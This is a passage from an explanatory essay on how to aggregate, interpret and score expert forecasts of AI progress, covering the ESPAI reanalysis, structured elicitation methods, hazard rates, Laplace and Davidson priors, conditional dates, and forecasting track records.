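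None of these rules can produce a probability above the highest individual answer, even when the combined evidence justifies one. Suppose an event starts out as likely as not, and two people with separate pieces of evidence each conclude that it is 80% likely. Someone with both pieces should say 94%, because each multiplies the odds by four, but all three rules give 80%. This is one reason averaging well-calibrated forecasts can produce a badly calibrated one, a result that *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* acknowledges in a note on its method. The problem is probably smaller for AI researchers, because they read many of the same papers and so share much of their evidence.

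### The 2024 reanalysis of ESPAI

Adamczewski tested how much these choices matter by reanalysing the 2023 survey. He used more flexible curves that pass through all three of a person's points, took the median instead of the mean, and combined the answers about HLMI and FAOL with equal weight.

| Questions | Curves | Pooling rule | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only | Gamma | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
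| FAOL only | Gamma | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL | Flexible | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His table has 2110 for an even chance of FAOL, while the published figure is 2116.)

Adamczewski tried several families of curves and two ways of measuring the fit, and none changed the combined result much, even though many of the gamma fits were poor. He doesn't fully understand why, but points out that most of the individual fits were acceptable. Critics of ESPAI therefore have little reason to worry about the gamma distribution, at least for the headline year.

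The headline date moved from 2047 to 2073, almost entirely because Adamczewski included the FAOL answers. He notes that his method and the original one give very similar 50% dates for each question on its own. The pooling rule matters more for low and high probabilities. If he had combined the two questions using the mean, the 80% date would have fallen somewhere between 2110 and 2843, but with the median it is 2103. The invented experts show the same pattern, with the median below the mean at five years and above it at fifty.

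He has very little confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it mainly because it works equally well for years and probabilities. He is moderately confident about combining the questions. He argues that people will quote one date whatever the researchers publish, and that they nearly always pick the one for HLMI. Of 20 articles citing the survey, six gave a date only for HLMI, one gave dates for both HLMI and FAOL, and 13 gave neither.

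Adamczewski's reanalysis of ESPAI combined the answers to two questions into one date, 2073. This is defensible, since ESPAI already blends two question formats whose answers differ by 17 years. But the two questions' own dates are more than sixty years apart, and 2073 falls between them, so it doesn't describe the typical answer to either. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, the title of a forum post about the reanalysis, is true only in the sense that people had mostly been told the earlier date, the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts recommended the reanalysis in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and planned to use Adamczewski's code for later rounds. Anyone comparing dates from different rounds should therefore check that the same method produced both.

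### How much of the spread is disagreement

If a hundred experts all give a 30% chance that a problem will be solved, the average is 30%. The average is also 30% if thirty are certain it will be solved and seventy are certain it won't. In the first case, the experts agree that the outcome is uncertain. In the second, at least thirty of them are badly wrong, and it would be worth finding out what they disagree about before relying on any number.

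ESPAI's answers about FAOL come close to the second case. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found that one large cluster of people gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%. The HLMI answers also vary widely, but without such a clear split. In his combined forecast, the chance of full automation by 2048 is 20%, but the middle half of respondents' answers range from 1% to 60%. He is most confident about his recommendation to publish that range alongside the curve.

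LEAP has measured how much of the variation in its forecasts comes from disagreement. For quantities such as the share of working hours that AI will assist, each panelist gives a median and the values they think the outcome has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. The researchers fit a curve to each person's answers and pool the curves with a weighted mean. They then split the variance, a standard measure of spread, into two parts:

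total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of the individual means

The first part measures how unsure each person is, and the second how much people disagree. Across all the questions of this type, individual uncertainty made up 49% of the total variation and disagreement 51%, but the shares varied by question. For working hours, individual uncertainty made up 65% of the variation in forecasts for 2025 and 53% in forecasts for 2030. For the share of drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs in 2030, it made up 41%.

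An even split indicates a lot of disagreement. Ana's and Carla's waits differ by a factor of ten, yet applying the same formula to the three experts' forecasts of the solution date attributes only about 29% of the variance to disagreement. The LEAP figure is rough, though, because variance depends heavily on the ends of each person's curve, which the researchers had to extrapolate. It also leaves out yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem. The split could be quite different for a forecast about continual learning.

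### Getting experts to exchange reasons

Surveys like ESPAI combine experts' answers without letting the experts learn from each other. Several older methods do allow this, and the oldest well-known one is Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire privately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and often some of the reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity should make it easier for experts to change their minds and harder for a famous professor to dominate.

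Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed the Delphi experiments in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. Delphi was more accurate than simply averaging separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. It was more accurate than ordinary group discussion in five comparisons, less accurate in one and tied in two. Many of these experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, so they are weak evidence about specialists forecasting their own field. Agreement in the final round isn't strong evidence either, since people may move towards the group's median just because they have seen it.

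The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) puts more emphasis on discussion. Experts research the question and give a private estimate, discuss the evidence and the meaning of the question as a group, then give a second private estimate. The organiser usually takes the mean of the second estimates. *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming et al., 2018) tested the method with 76 people in eight groups, who forecast 14 outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef. The group averages almost always beat individuals, and the second round improved accuracy further. Part of the benefit came from clearing up ambiguous wording, which would be especially useful when asking whether continual learning has been "solved".

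In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts agree on one distribution as a group. They first make private judgements. A facilitator then shows them the curves fitted to those judgements and leads a discussion, and the group decides what a rational and impartial observer would believe after hearing it. The result is a forecast with stated reasons, and the method is well established in areas such as drug development. But few studies have directly tested its accuracy, and a confident speaker or a skilful facilitator can strongly influence the outcome. Any report of a SHELF forecast should include the private curves, because the agreed one doesn't show how far apart the experts started.

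Discussion doesn't always bring forecasters into agreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts forecast alone, then exchanged arguments in teams over several months and revised their answers. The organisers also rewarded persuasive reasoning. The two groups still ended far apart on the largest risks. Grace and colleagues cite median probabilities that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 of 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, roughly an eightfold difference.

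This suggests that the disagreement had little to do with people not having heard the other side's arguments, so a round of discussion probably won't settle the question of when alignment will be solved. The discussion may still have improved people's reasons or their answers to other questions.

### Giving better forecasters more weight

Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by how well they do on a test. Along with the real questions, each expert answers ten or more test questions whose answers the organiser knows and the experts don't. For each question, they give three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If a well-calibrated expert answers 20 test questions, about one true answer should fall below the lowest value, nine between the lowest and middle values, nine between the middle and highest values, and one above the highest.

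Experts also score better for narrower ranges, since anyone can be right by giving enormous ones. The organiser multiplies this score by the calibration score to get each expert's weight. Experts with poor enough calibration get a weight of zero. The combined forecast is the weighted mean of the individual distributions.

The evidence for performance weighting is stronger than the evidence for SHELF. In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 professional studies. They set the weights using 80% of the test questions and checked the forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33. The gain came from narrower ranges, as the performance-weighted forecasts were somewhat less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones. Success on held-out test questions also doesn't guarantee success on the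 real question, which may be much harder.

Good test questions about research breakthroughs are very hard to find. The organiser must know the answer and the expert must not, but every AI researcher already knows when the major past breakthroughs happened. Experts don't know when future breakthroughs will happen, but the organiser may have to wait decades to find out, and the weights are needed now.

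Short-term questions about rare events don't distinguish well between experts either. Suppose one expert gives each of ten unlikely breakthroughs a 10% chance of happening next year, another gives each 2%, and none happens. If the events are independent, this outcome had a 35% chance under the first expert's forecasts and an 82% chance under the second's, so it favours the second expert by only about 2.3 to 1. AI breakthroughs are also related, since one new method can solve several problems at once, so the ten questions would provide even less information.

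Organisers can use more predictable questions instead, such as next year's benchmark scores or spending on AI. LEAP scores its panelists on questions like these, and the results should show whose ranges are far too narrow. But extending a trend in benchmark scores is a different skill from judging whether anyone will find a method that doesn't exist yet, so being good at the first may not make someone good at the second. For a forecast about continual learning, it is more sensible to weight the experts equally and publish each one's record on short-term questions beside their answer than to exclude anyone because of that record.

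## Reading a probability over a few years

A forecast such as "10 to 40% within five years" covers the whole period. Readers often need something more specific, such as the chance of a solution next year, or the chance that remains after two of the five years pass without one. The hazard rate links these figures. It is the chance that the problem is solved in the next year, given that it has not been solved yet.

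### From five years to one

The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate, h, is the same every year. For a problem to be still open after n years, it has to stay open in each of them, and the chance of that is (1 − h)^n. Someone who gives a probability p of a solution within n years must therefore think that (1 − h)^n equals 1 − p, so:

h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

At the lower end of the band, p is 10% and n is 5. The fifth root of 0.9 is about 0.979, so the hazard rate is 2.1% a year. At the upper end, where p is 40%, the rate is 9.7%. Dividing p by five would give 2% and 8%. Division works well for small probabilities but becomes less accurate as they grow. A 90% probability within five years implies a hazard rate of 37% a year, about twice the 18% that division gives.

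Suppose two years pass without a solution. The chance of a solution in the remaining three is 1 − (1 − h)^3, which is 6.1% at the lower end and 26.4% at the upper end, so 10 to 40% is now too high for the original deadline. If the rate is constant, that range still applies to a new five-year period starting today. A researcher could therefore say "30% within five years" every year for a decade without contradiction, and at that rate there would be a 49% chance of ten years without a solution.

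Hazard rates can also rise or fall. All three patterns below give a 40% chance over five years:

| Hazard rate | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Chance left after two years without a solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 3.2% | 6.4% | 9.6% | 12.8% | 16.0% | 34% |
| Constant | 9.7% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 26% |
| Falling | 16.0% | 12.8% | 9.6% | 6.4% | 3.2% | 18% |

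At the 10% end of the band, the same patterns leave 8%, 6% and 4%. A rising rate makes sense when researchers still have preliminary steps to finish, or when spending on the problem is growing quickly. A falling rate makes sense when everyone is trying a promising new method that will probably work soon or not at all. Readers can't tell which pattern a forecaster has in mind from a five-year figure alone, but they can if the same person also gives a two-year figure. The rising pattern implies 9% for the first two years, the constant one 18% and the falling one 27%.

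A reader with the whole curve doesn't need to assume any pattern. If F(a) is the probability of a solution by year a, the chance of one by a later year b, given that year a ended without one, is:

[F(b) − F(a)] / [1 − F(a)]

The invented forecaster in the first section gave continual learning a 30% chance of being solved by the end of 2031 and 50% by 2040. If 2031 ends without a solution, their chance of a solution by 2040 becomes 20/70, or 29%. Their curve also implies a hazard rate of about 7% a year until 2031, between 3% and 4% for most of the next three decades, and only 1.3% after 2060. The falling rate may reflect the forecaster's uncertainty about how hard the problem is, rather than a belief that AI research will slow down that much, which few people hold.

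### Learning from quiet years

Suppose a reader thinks continual learning is either fairly easy, with a hazard rate of 20% a year, or very hard, with a rate of 2%, and considers the two equally likely. The chance of a solution next year is then the average of the two rates, 11%.

Three years then pass without a solution. If the problem is fairly easy, the chance of that was 0.8³, or 51%. If it is very hard, the chance was 0.98³, or 94%. Both possibilities started with equal weight, so the probability that the problem is fairly easy is now 51/(51 + 94), or 35%. The chance of a solution next year is therefore 35% of 20% plus 65% of 2%, or 8.3%.

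| Years without a solution | Weight on the fast rate | Chance of a solution next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11% |
| 3 | 35% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 12% | 4.1% |

The problem's hazard rate, its chance of being solved in a given year if it is still unsolved, stays the same throughout. The reader's estimate of that rate falls because each year without a solution is evidence that the problem is hard. A sensible probability curve therefore often flattens over time, and a forecaster who has been wrong for ten years should usually lower their estimate of the rate as well as predict a later date.

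Three years without an announced solution are weaker evidence against the fast rate if a company could have solved the problem in secret. If half of all solutions would stay secret for the whole period, the weight on the fast rate falls only to 44%, and there is a 16% chance that somebody has already solved the problem. Most of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected companies or governments to keep more of their advanced systems to themselves, so secrecy may become a serious difficulty for outside forecasters.

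The calculation also uses only one fact, that nobody has announced a solution. If continual learning is still unsolved in 2029 but AI systems need half as many corrections each year, a reader may reasonably raise the next year's chance. The update for years without an announced solution is a starting point for readers who have little other evidence or don't trust their interpretation of it.

### Two reference points

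The example needed two rates and a weight for each, and somebody with no idea how hard a problem is can't supply them. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for this situation. He imagined a person who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen every day so far, and treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. At the start, every chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Applied to a problem that has resisted n years of work, his rule gives these results:

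- Chance of a solution next year: 1/(n + 2)
- Chance of a solution within the next m years: m/(n + m + 1)

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) applied the rule to AGI. He counted 64 years of failure from 1956, when the field is usually said to have begun, to 2020. The rule gave a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036. A reader who thinks AGI still didn't exist at the end of 2026 would count 70 years of failure and get a 6.6% chance of AGI within the next five years.

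Davidson thinks these figures are much too high because the rule starts by giving a 50% chance of success in the first year, before any failures. In 1956, it would have given AGI a 91% chance within ten years. The result also depends heavily on the year you choose as the start of serious work. For continual learning, counting from 1990 gives a 12% chance of success in the five years after 2026, while counting from 2017 gives 33%.

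Instead, he chooses the first year's chance by looking at other ambitious technologies, so he calls the result semi-informative. If that chance is 1/X, the simplest version of his method gives a 1/(X + n) chance of success in the next year after n years of failure. Choosing X therefore means estimating, as of the start of the work, how many years would give about a 50% chance of success. Davidson favours values of X between 100 and 1,000 for AGI. With X at 300, his method gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

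Years of failure barely change the estimate of someone who starts with a low annual chance. With X at 300, 64 years of failure lower the annual chance only from 0.33% to 0.27%, whereas under Laplace's rule they lower it from 50% to 1.5%. Davidson therefore argues that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against building it by 2036. In his framework, a probability below about 5% comes mainly from having expected, before the work began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

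A calendar year may also be the wrong thing to count, because researchers can attempt far more in a year when the field is large and computing power is plentiful. Davidson also tried defining a trial as a given percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the computing power used to develop the largest systems. Both were growing quickly, so many trials would fall in the years before 2036:

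| What counts as a trial | Low first chance | Central | High first chance | High first chance, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researchers' work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

He combined these versions in the same way as the two rates above, giving each an initial weight and then reducing the weight of those that made the long failure more surprising. He also put 10% on AGI being impossible. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 8%, and plausible choices gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

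A reader who commented on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explainer by the research group Epoch AI, called the method "useless" because there is no clear-cut first trial for its starting probability to describe. The objection to the word "trial" is fair, but Davidson shows that the method is equivalent to a probability distribution over the total time or effort that AGI will take, which people can have views about. Those views are mostly guesses, as he says himself, and the answer depends on them more than on anything else.

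A rate taken from other problems' records can also fail badly when researchers get a new tool. Between 2000 and July 2025, mathematicians solved one of the seven Clay problems, which is one solution in roughly 150 years of waiting if each problem's years count separately. At that rate, the chance of a solution to at least one of the other six within five years was about 18%. Computer-checked proofs for two of them appeared within three months of each other in 2026.

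These methods are most useful for showing how much a forecast relies on specific evidence. For a problem with decades of failed attempts behind it, Laplace's generous rule gives roughly 5 to 12% within five years. A forecaster who says 40% is claiming to know something about current research that isn't reflected in the record of failed attempts. The forecaster may well know such a thing, and the reader should ask what it is.

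### A forecast given in ranges

ESPAI's question about true reasons, which Grace and colleagues asked in October 2023, looked five years ahead to typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028. By "true reasons" they meant that the AI correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way people can understand. The decision itself need not be correct. Respondents chose one of five ranges:

| Answer | Probability | Share of respondents |
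|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 26% |
| Unlikely | 10–40% | 35% |
| Even odds | 40–60% | 20% |
| Likely | 60–90% | 15% |
| Very likely | Over 90% | 5% |

The paper gives the range for even odds as "20%", which must be a mistake, since the related question about 2043 uses 40 to 60%. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

The answers determine the average probability only loosely, because respondents chose ranges rather than exact numbers. If everyone's true estimate was at the bottom of their range, the average is 0.35 × 10 + 0.20 × 40 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.05 × 90, or about 25%. If everyone's was at the top, it is about 47%. Taking the middle of every range gives 36%, which is a reasonable estimate but not a figure the respondents gave. More respondents would not have removed this uncertainty, since they too would have chosen ranges.

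"Experts think it unlikely" fairly summarizes the median answer, but 40% of respondents put the chance at 40% or higher. The same answers could support a headline about widespread doubt or one about a large minority who expected success.

The question also differs from most forecasts of a solution because it is about what typical systems will be like in 2028. If a laboratory found a way in 2027 to make AI explain itself truthfully, the answer would still be no if few products used it. Converting the answers to a hazard rate is therefore only approximate. For someone who chose "unlikely" in 2023 and considers the problem unsolved three years later, a constant hazard rate gives a 4 to 18% chance of a solution in the remaining two years. That is probably too high, since developers would need some of those two years to put a solution into ordinary products.

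### Dates with an "if" attached

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median forecast for AGI as 2050 in the heading above its results. The panelists estimated how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, and separately when this will happen if it does. The 2050 median therefore does not imply an even chance of AGI by 2050.

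The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Under this definition, the system can cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority will agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming this happens by then, the experts' medians were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

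To remove the condition, multiply each of those probabilities by 80%:

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%. If it rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% around 2057. ESPAI's latest date for an even chance of HLMI is 2042, so the gap between the two surveys is about 15 years, not eight. The gap is even more striking because HLMI should be harder to reach than the institute's AGI, since it covers physical work and has to be cheaper than people. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047, so their overall chance by 2047 is about 40%.

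These products are approximate, because multiplying the medians of two questions doesn't always give the median of the combined answers. Suppose three experts answer as follows:

| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050 if it happens | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Second | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Third | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

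Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median expert gives an overall chance of 27%. The two figures would match if the experts who think AGI most likely also expected it soonest. Real panelists probably tend to answer this way, which makes 40% a fair estimate, but only their individual answers could confirm it.

Other conditions are easier to miss. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean automated researchers so good that a company would rather rely on them alone than employ the best human team without AI. The prediction assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If a reader takes "probably" to mean 70%, and thinks there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would push the date past 2027, the overall chance is 80% of 70%, or 56%. The forecasters call for such a slowdown in the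 same post, so readers have good reason to estimate its probability separately.

### Several problems at once

The forum post from the first section lists six problems that stand between current systems and AGI. If a forecaster gives each of them a 40% chance of a solution by 2035, the chance of solving all six depends on how they are linked:

| Link between the problems | All six solved | At least one solved |
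|---|---|---|
| None (independent) | 0.4% | 95% |
| A shared cause | 6% | 73% |
| They stand or fall together | 40% | 40% |

In the first row, the six problems are independent, so the chance of solving all six is 40% raised to the sixth power. In the second row, there is an even chance that some general advance arrives, such as a much better way of training. Each problem has a 70% chance of being solved if the advance arrives and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each problem still has a 40% chance overall, but solving all six is about 14 times as likely as in the first row.

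Independence is usually a bad assumption for AI. All six problems draw on the same researchers, computers and methods, and a system that learned continually might well need less data. Arguments that reach a tiny probability for AGI by multiplying the probabilities of a long list of requirements often depend heavily on ignoring these links. Even with the links, the probability of solving all six can't exceed that of solving the least likely one, which is 40%.

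Readers can also check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose the forecaster gives each of the six problems a 40% chance, says that AGI needs all six solutions, and gives AGI a 30% chance by 2035. These probabilities are consistent only if the six problems are very closely linked. If they were independent, each would need a chance of about 82%. A forecaster who has considered the problems one at a time may not have noticed this.

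A list of requirements can also change the shape of the curve. Davidson tried one version of his model in which researchers must reach several goals to build AGI, each with its own probability, and another in which they must reach the goals in order. Both versions lowered the chance of success in the first decades, when too many goals were left, but made little difference to his estimate for 2036, because he made no assumption in them about how many goals researchers had already reached by 2020.

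The same issue arises with a list of dangers, where people usually care about the chance that at least one occurs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, between 2025 and 2030 if current trends continue. If all 18 had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if they were independent and 10% if they always happened together.

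The study's researchers warn against combining the 18 figures into one because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). For instance, a single AI-assisted cyberattack could fall under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The warning is sensible, but it leaves governments without the figure they would most want, the chance of at least one such catastrophe by 2030. The organisers could have asked each expert for that figure directly.

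### Whether the width of a band matters

Forecasters disagree about whether "10 to 40%" gives readers any information that "25%" doesn't. One view is that it doesn't, because someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 10% or 40% has an overall estimate of 25%, and should act like someone who is confident the chance is 25%. Suppose a safety programme costs $3 million and is worth $10 million if continual learning is solved within five years, but nothing otherwise. It is worth funding if the chance is above 30%. At 25%, the expected benefit is $2.5 million, which is less than the cost, whether the estimate comes from detailed evidence or from two guesses.

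The opposing view is that people often have no basis for weighting the values inside a band of probabilities, so reducing the band to 25% adds false precision. A researcher may have reasons to rule out 5% and 60% but none to prefer 20% to 30%. On this view, the researcher should report the band itself, and a cautious person might adopt a plan only if it looks good at every probability in the band.

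That rule can make people turn down a certain profit. Suppose the researcher is offered a ticket for 15 cents that pays $1 if continual learning is solved within five years. At 10%, the ticket is worth 10 cents, so they refuse. They are also offered a ticket for 75 cents that pays $1 if it isn't solved. At 40%, this ticket is worth 60 cents, so they refuse again. But the two tickets together cost 90 cents and are certain to pay $1. Defenders of bands can reply that a sensible person would consider both offers at once and buy the pair. This works if both offers are available at the same time, but someone who refuses the first without knowing about the second has still lost a sure 10 cents.

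The first view is more convincing for a single decision that has to be made now. Anyone who must choose will act as if the probability were above or below 30%, and it is better to do that deliberately. But few decisions are that simple, so the width can still be useful, mostly for considering what the reader might learn later.

Suppose a study could establish whether the true chance is 10% or 40%. The funder would save their money at 10%, and at 40% would fund the programme and expect to gain $1 million. The two results are equally likely, so the study is worth up to $500,000. It is worth nothing to a funder whose estimate would stay at 25% whatever the result. A wide band is therefore a reason to pay for evidence, start with a small programme that can grow, or wait if little would be lost by waiting, but it is a poor reason to do nothing when the chance to act will soon be gone.

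The width also matters when one uncertainty affects several forecasts. If six problems each have an independent 25% chance of being solved, the chance of solving all six is 0.024%. Suppose instead that the chance is either 10% for every problem or 40% for every problem, with equal probability, depending on how productive AI research turns out to be. Each problem still has a 25% chance on average, but the chance of solving all six is 0.2%, more than eight times as high.

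None of this matters if the whole band is on one side of the threshold. A funder who needs only a 5% chance can go ahead at either 10% or 40%, and one who needs 50% can decline. When the threshold falls inside the band, the reader needs to know what the ends represent. In ESPAI's question about true reasons, a respondent who was sure the chance was 38% had to tick the same box as one who couldn't say whether it was 12% or 35%, so the width of that band doesn't measure anyone's uncertainty.

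On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues also published a range, giving a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The post has six authors, so 35% and 65% are plausibly the estimates of the least and most confident of them. If so, the range measures disagreement within the group, and each person's own uncertainty could span a wider range. The forecast covers just under 14 months, so a constant rate would be about 3 to 7% a month. At that rate, if no such system arrives in the first half of 2027, the chance of one arriving in the second half is 17 to 37%, though it should be higher for people who expect progress to speed up.

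These forecasters also revised their views sharply within three months. In August, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, saw a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, all of them expected one in 2027, mainly because of METR's new estimate of how fast Anthropic is making progress. They concluded that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%. The spread of that forecast was a poor guide to how far it might move.

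## Checking forecasts against what happened

Kokotajlo gave the recent speed-up less than a 4% chance. He may have been badly wrong, or he may have been unlucky, since events with a 4% chance still happen about one time in 25. We can't tell which from a single result, so checking a forecaster means scoring many forecasts together.

### Scoring a probability

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about a fifth of the events they call 20% likely will happen. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing which problems are close to a solution. If researchers solve a fifth of all open problems within five years, someone who gives every problem a 20% chance of being solved in that time is perfectly calibrated.

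The Brier score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that continual learning will have a solution within five years. If nobody finds one, they score 0.2², or 0.04. If somebody does, they score 0.8², or 0.64. Answering 50% guarantees a score of 0.25. (Some newer results use the Brier Index, which keeps the same rankings. As Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains, coin-flip answers get 50% on it and perfect foresight gets 100%.)

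Over many questions, honest answers get the best Brier scores. If the true chance is 20%, an answer of 20% scores 0.16 on average and an answer of 40% scores 0.20. On any one such question, though, the event has a one-in-five chance of happening, and if it does, the 40% answer gets the better score.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and an AI newsletter, who predicted among other things whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous behaviour, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average, 0.26, is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, but three questions are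 too few to show much about the forecasters' skill.

A short calculation gives an idea of how many questions are enough. Suppose one forecaster gives every problem on a list a 20% chance of a solution within five years, and another gives every problem 40%. Each problem that stays open favours the first forecaster by 0.8/0.6, or 1.33 to 1. Each solution favours the second by 0.4/0.2, or 2 to 1. Taking logarithms lets us add these up. If the true chance is 20%, the average evidence per question for the first forecaster is:

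0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.092

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln(20), which is 3.0, so reaching them takes about 33 independent questions on average. With 33 questions, there is still only about a 50% chance that the evidence will be that strong, and an 11% chance that it will point slightly towards the wrong forecaster. AISI's review found eight limitations in current AI, and they aren't independent. A five-year test of a forecaster will never have 33 separate fundamental problems in AI to use as questions.

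Forecasting tournaments have the same difficulty even with far more questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The people did better by 0.26 points per question, but if the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large more than 93% of the time. The previous round compared the two teams on 99 questions, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the people's lead of 1.25 points was also too small to show that they were better than the programs.

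A small set of questions can also make a decent record look bad. A critic claimed that Metaculus forecasts were near chance on yes-or-no questions about AI. The platform replied that this result came largely from using a small subset of its questions, and that its AI forecasts as a whole clearly beat naive guesses. The platform was judging its own record, but its point about sample size is sound.

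### Forecasts that came too late

The best-documented errors come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had answers by the middle of that year. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred:

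| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four results. The experts' probabilities were between two and four times as high as the superforecasters'. If the four results count as separate evidence, those ratios multiply to favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But better language models were behind all four, so someone who failed to foresee those models would have missed every result. If the four count as a single event, the evidence favours the experts by only between 2 to 1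 and 4 to 1, which is reason for only mild suspicion of the superforecasters' AI dates.

Across the full set of 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were also nearly equal in accuracy. In climate technology, both groups expected too much. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts in that field $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Specialists in both AI and climate technology were more optimistic about their own field than the superforecasters were, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate. The AI experts may have understood language models better, or they may have shared a general optimism that happened to be right for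 AI in this period.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was still no sign that the median beat extending the trend.

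LEAP's early results for AI look similar. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, its panel forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the experts' medians as 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, five years earlier than the experts' median forecast.

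The forecast missed, but the percentages make the size of the miss look more precise than it is. The problem set contained only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under the institute's post. When the panel answered, each of the four best models had solved one, and between them they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, the 95% interval around its score runs from about 15% to 58%. But later results make the forecast look worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out of 15.

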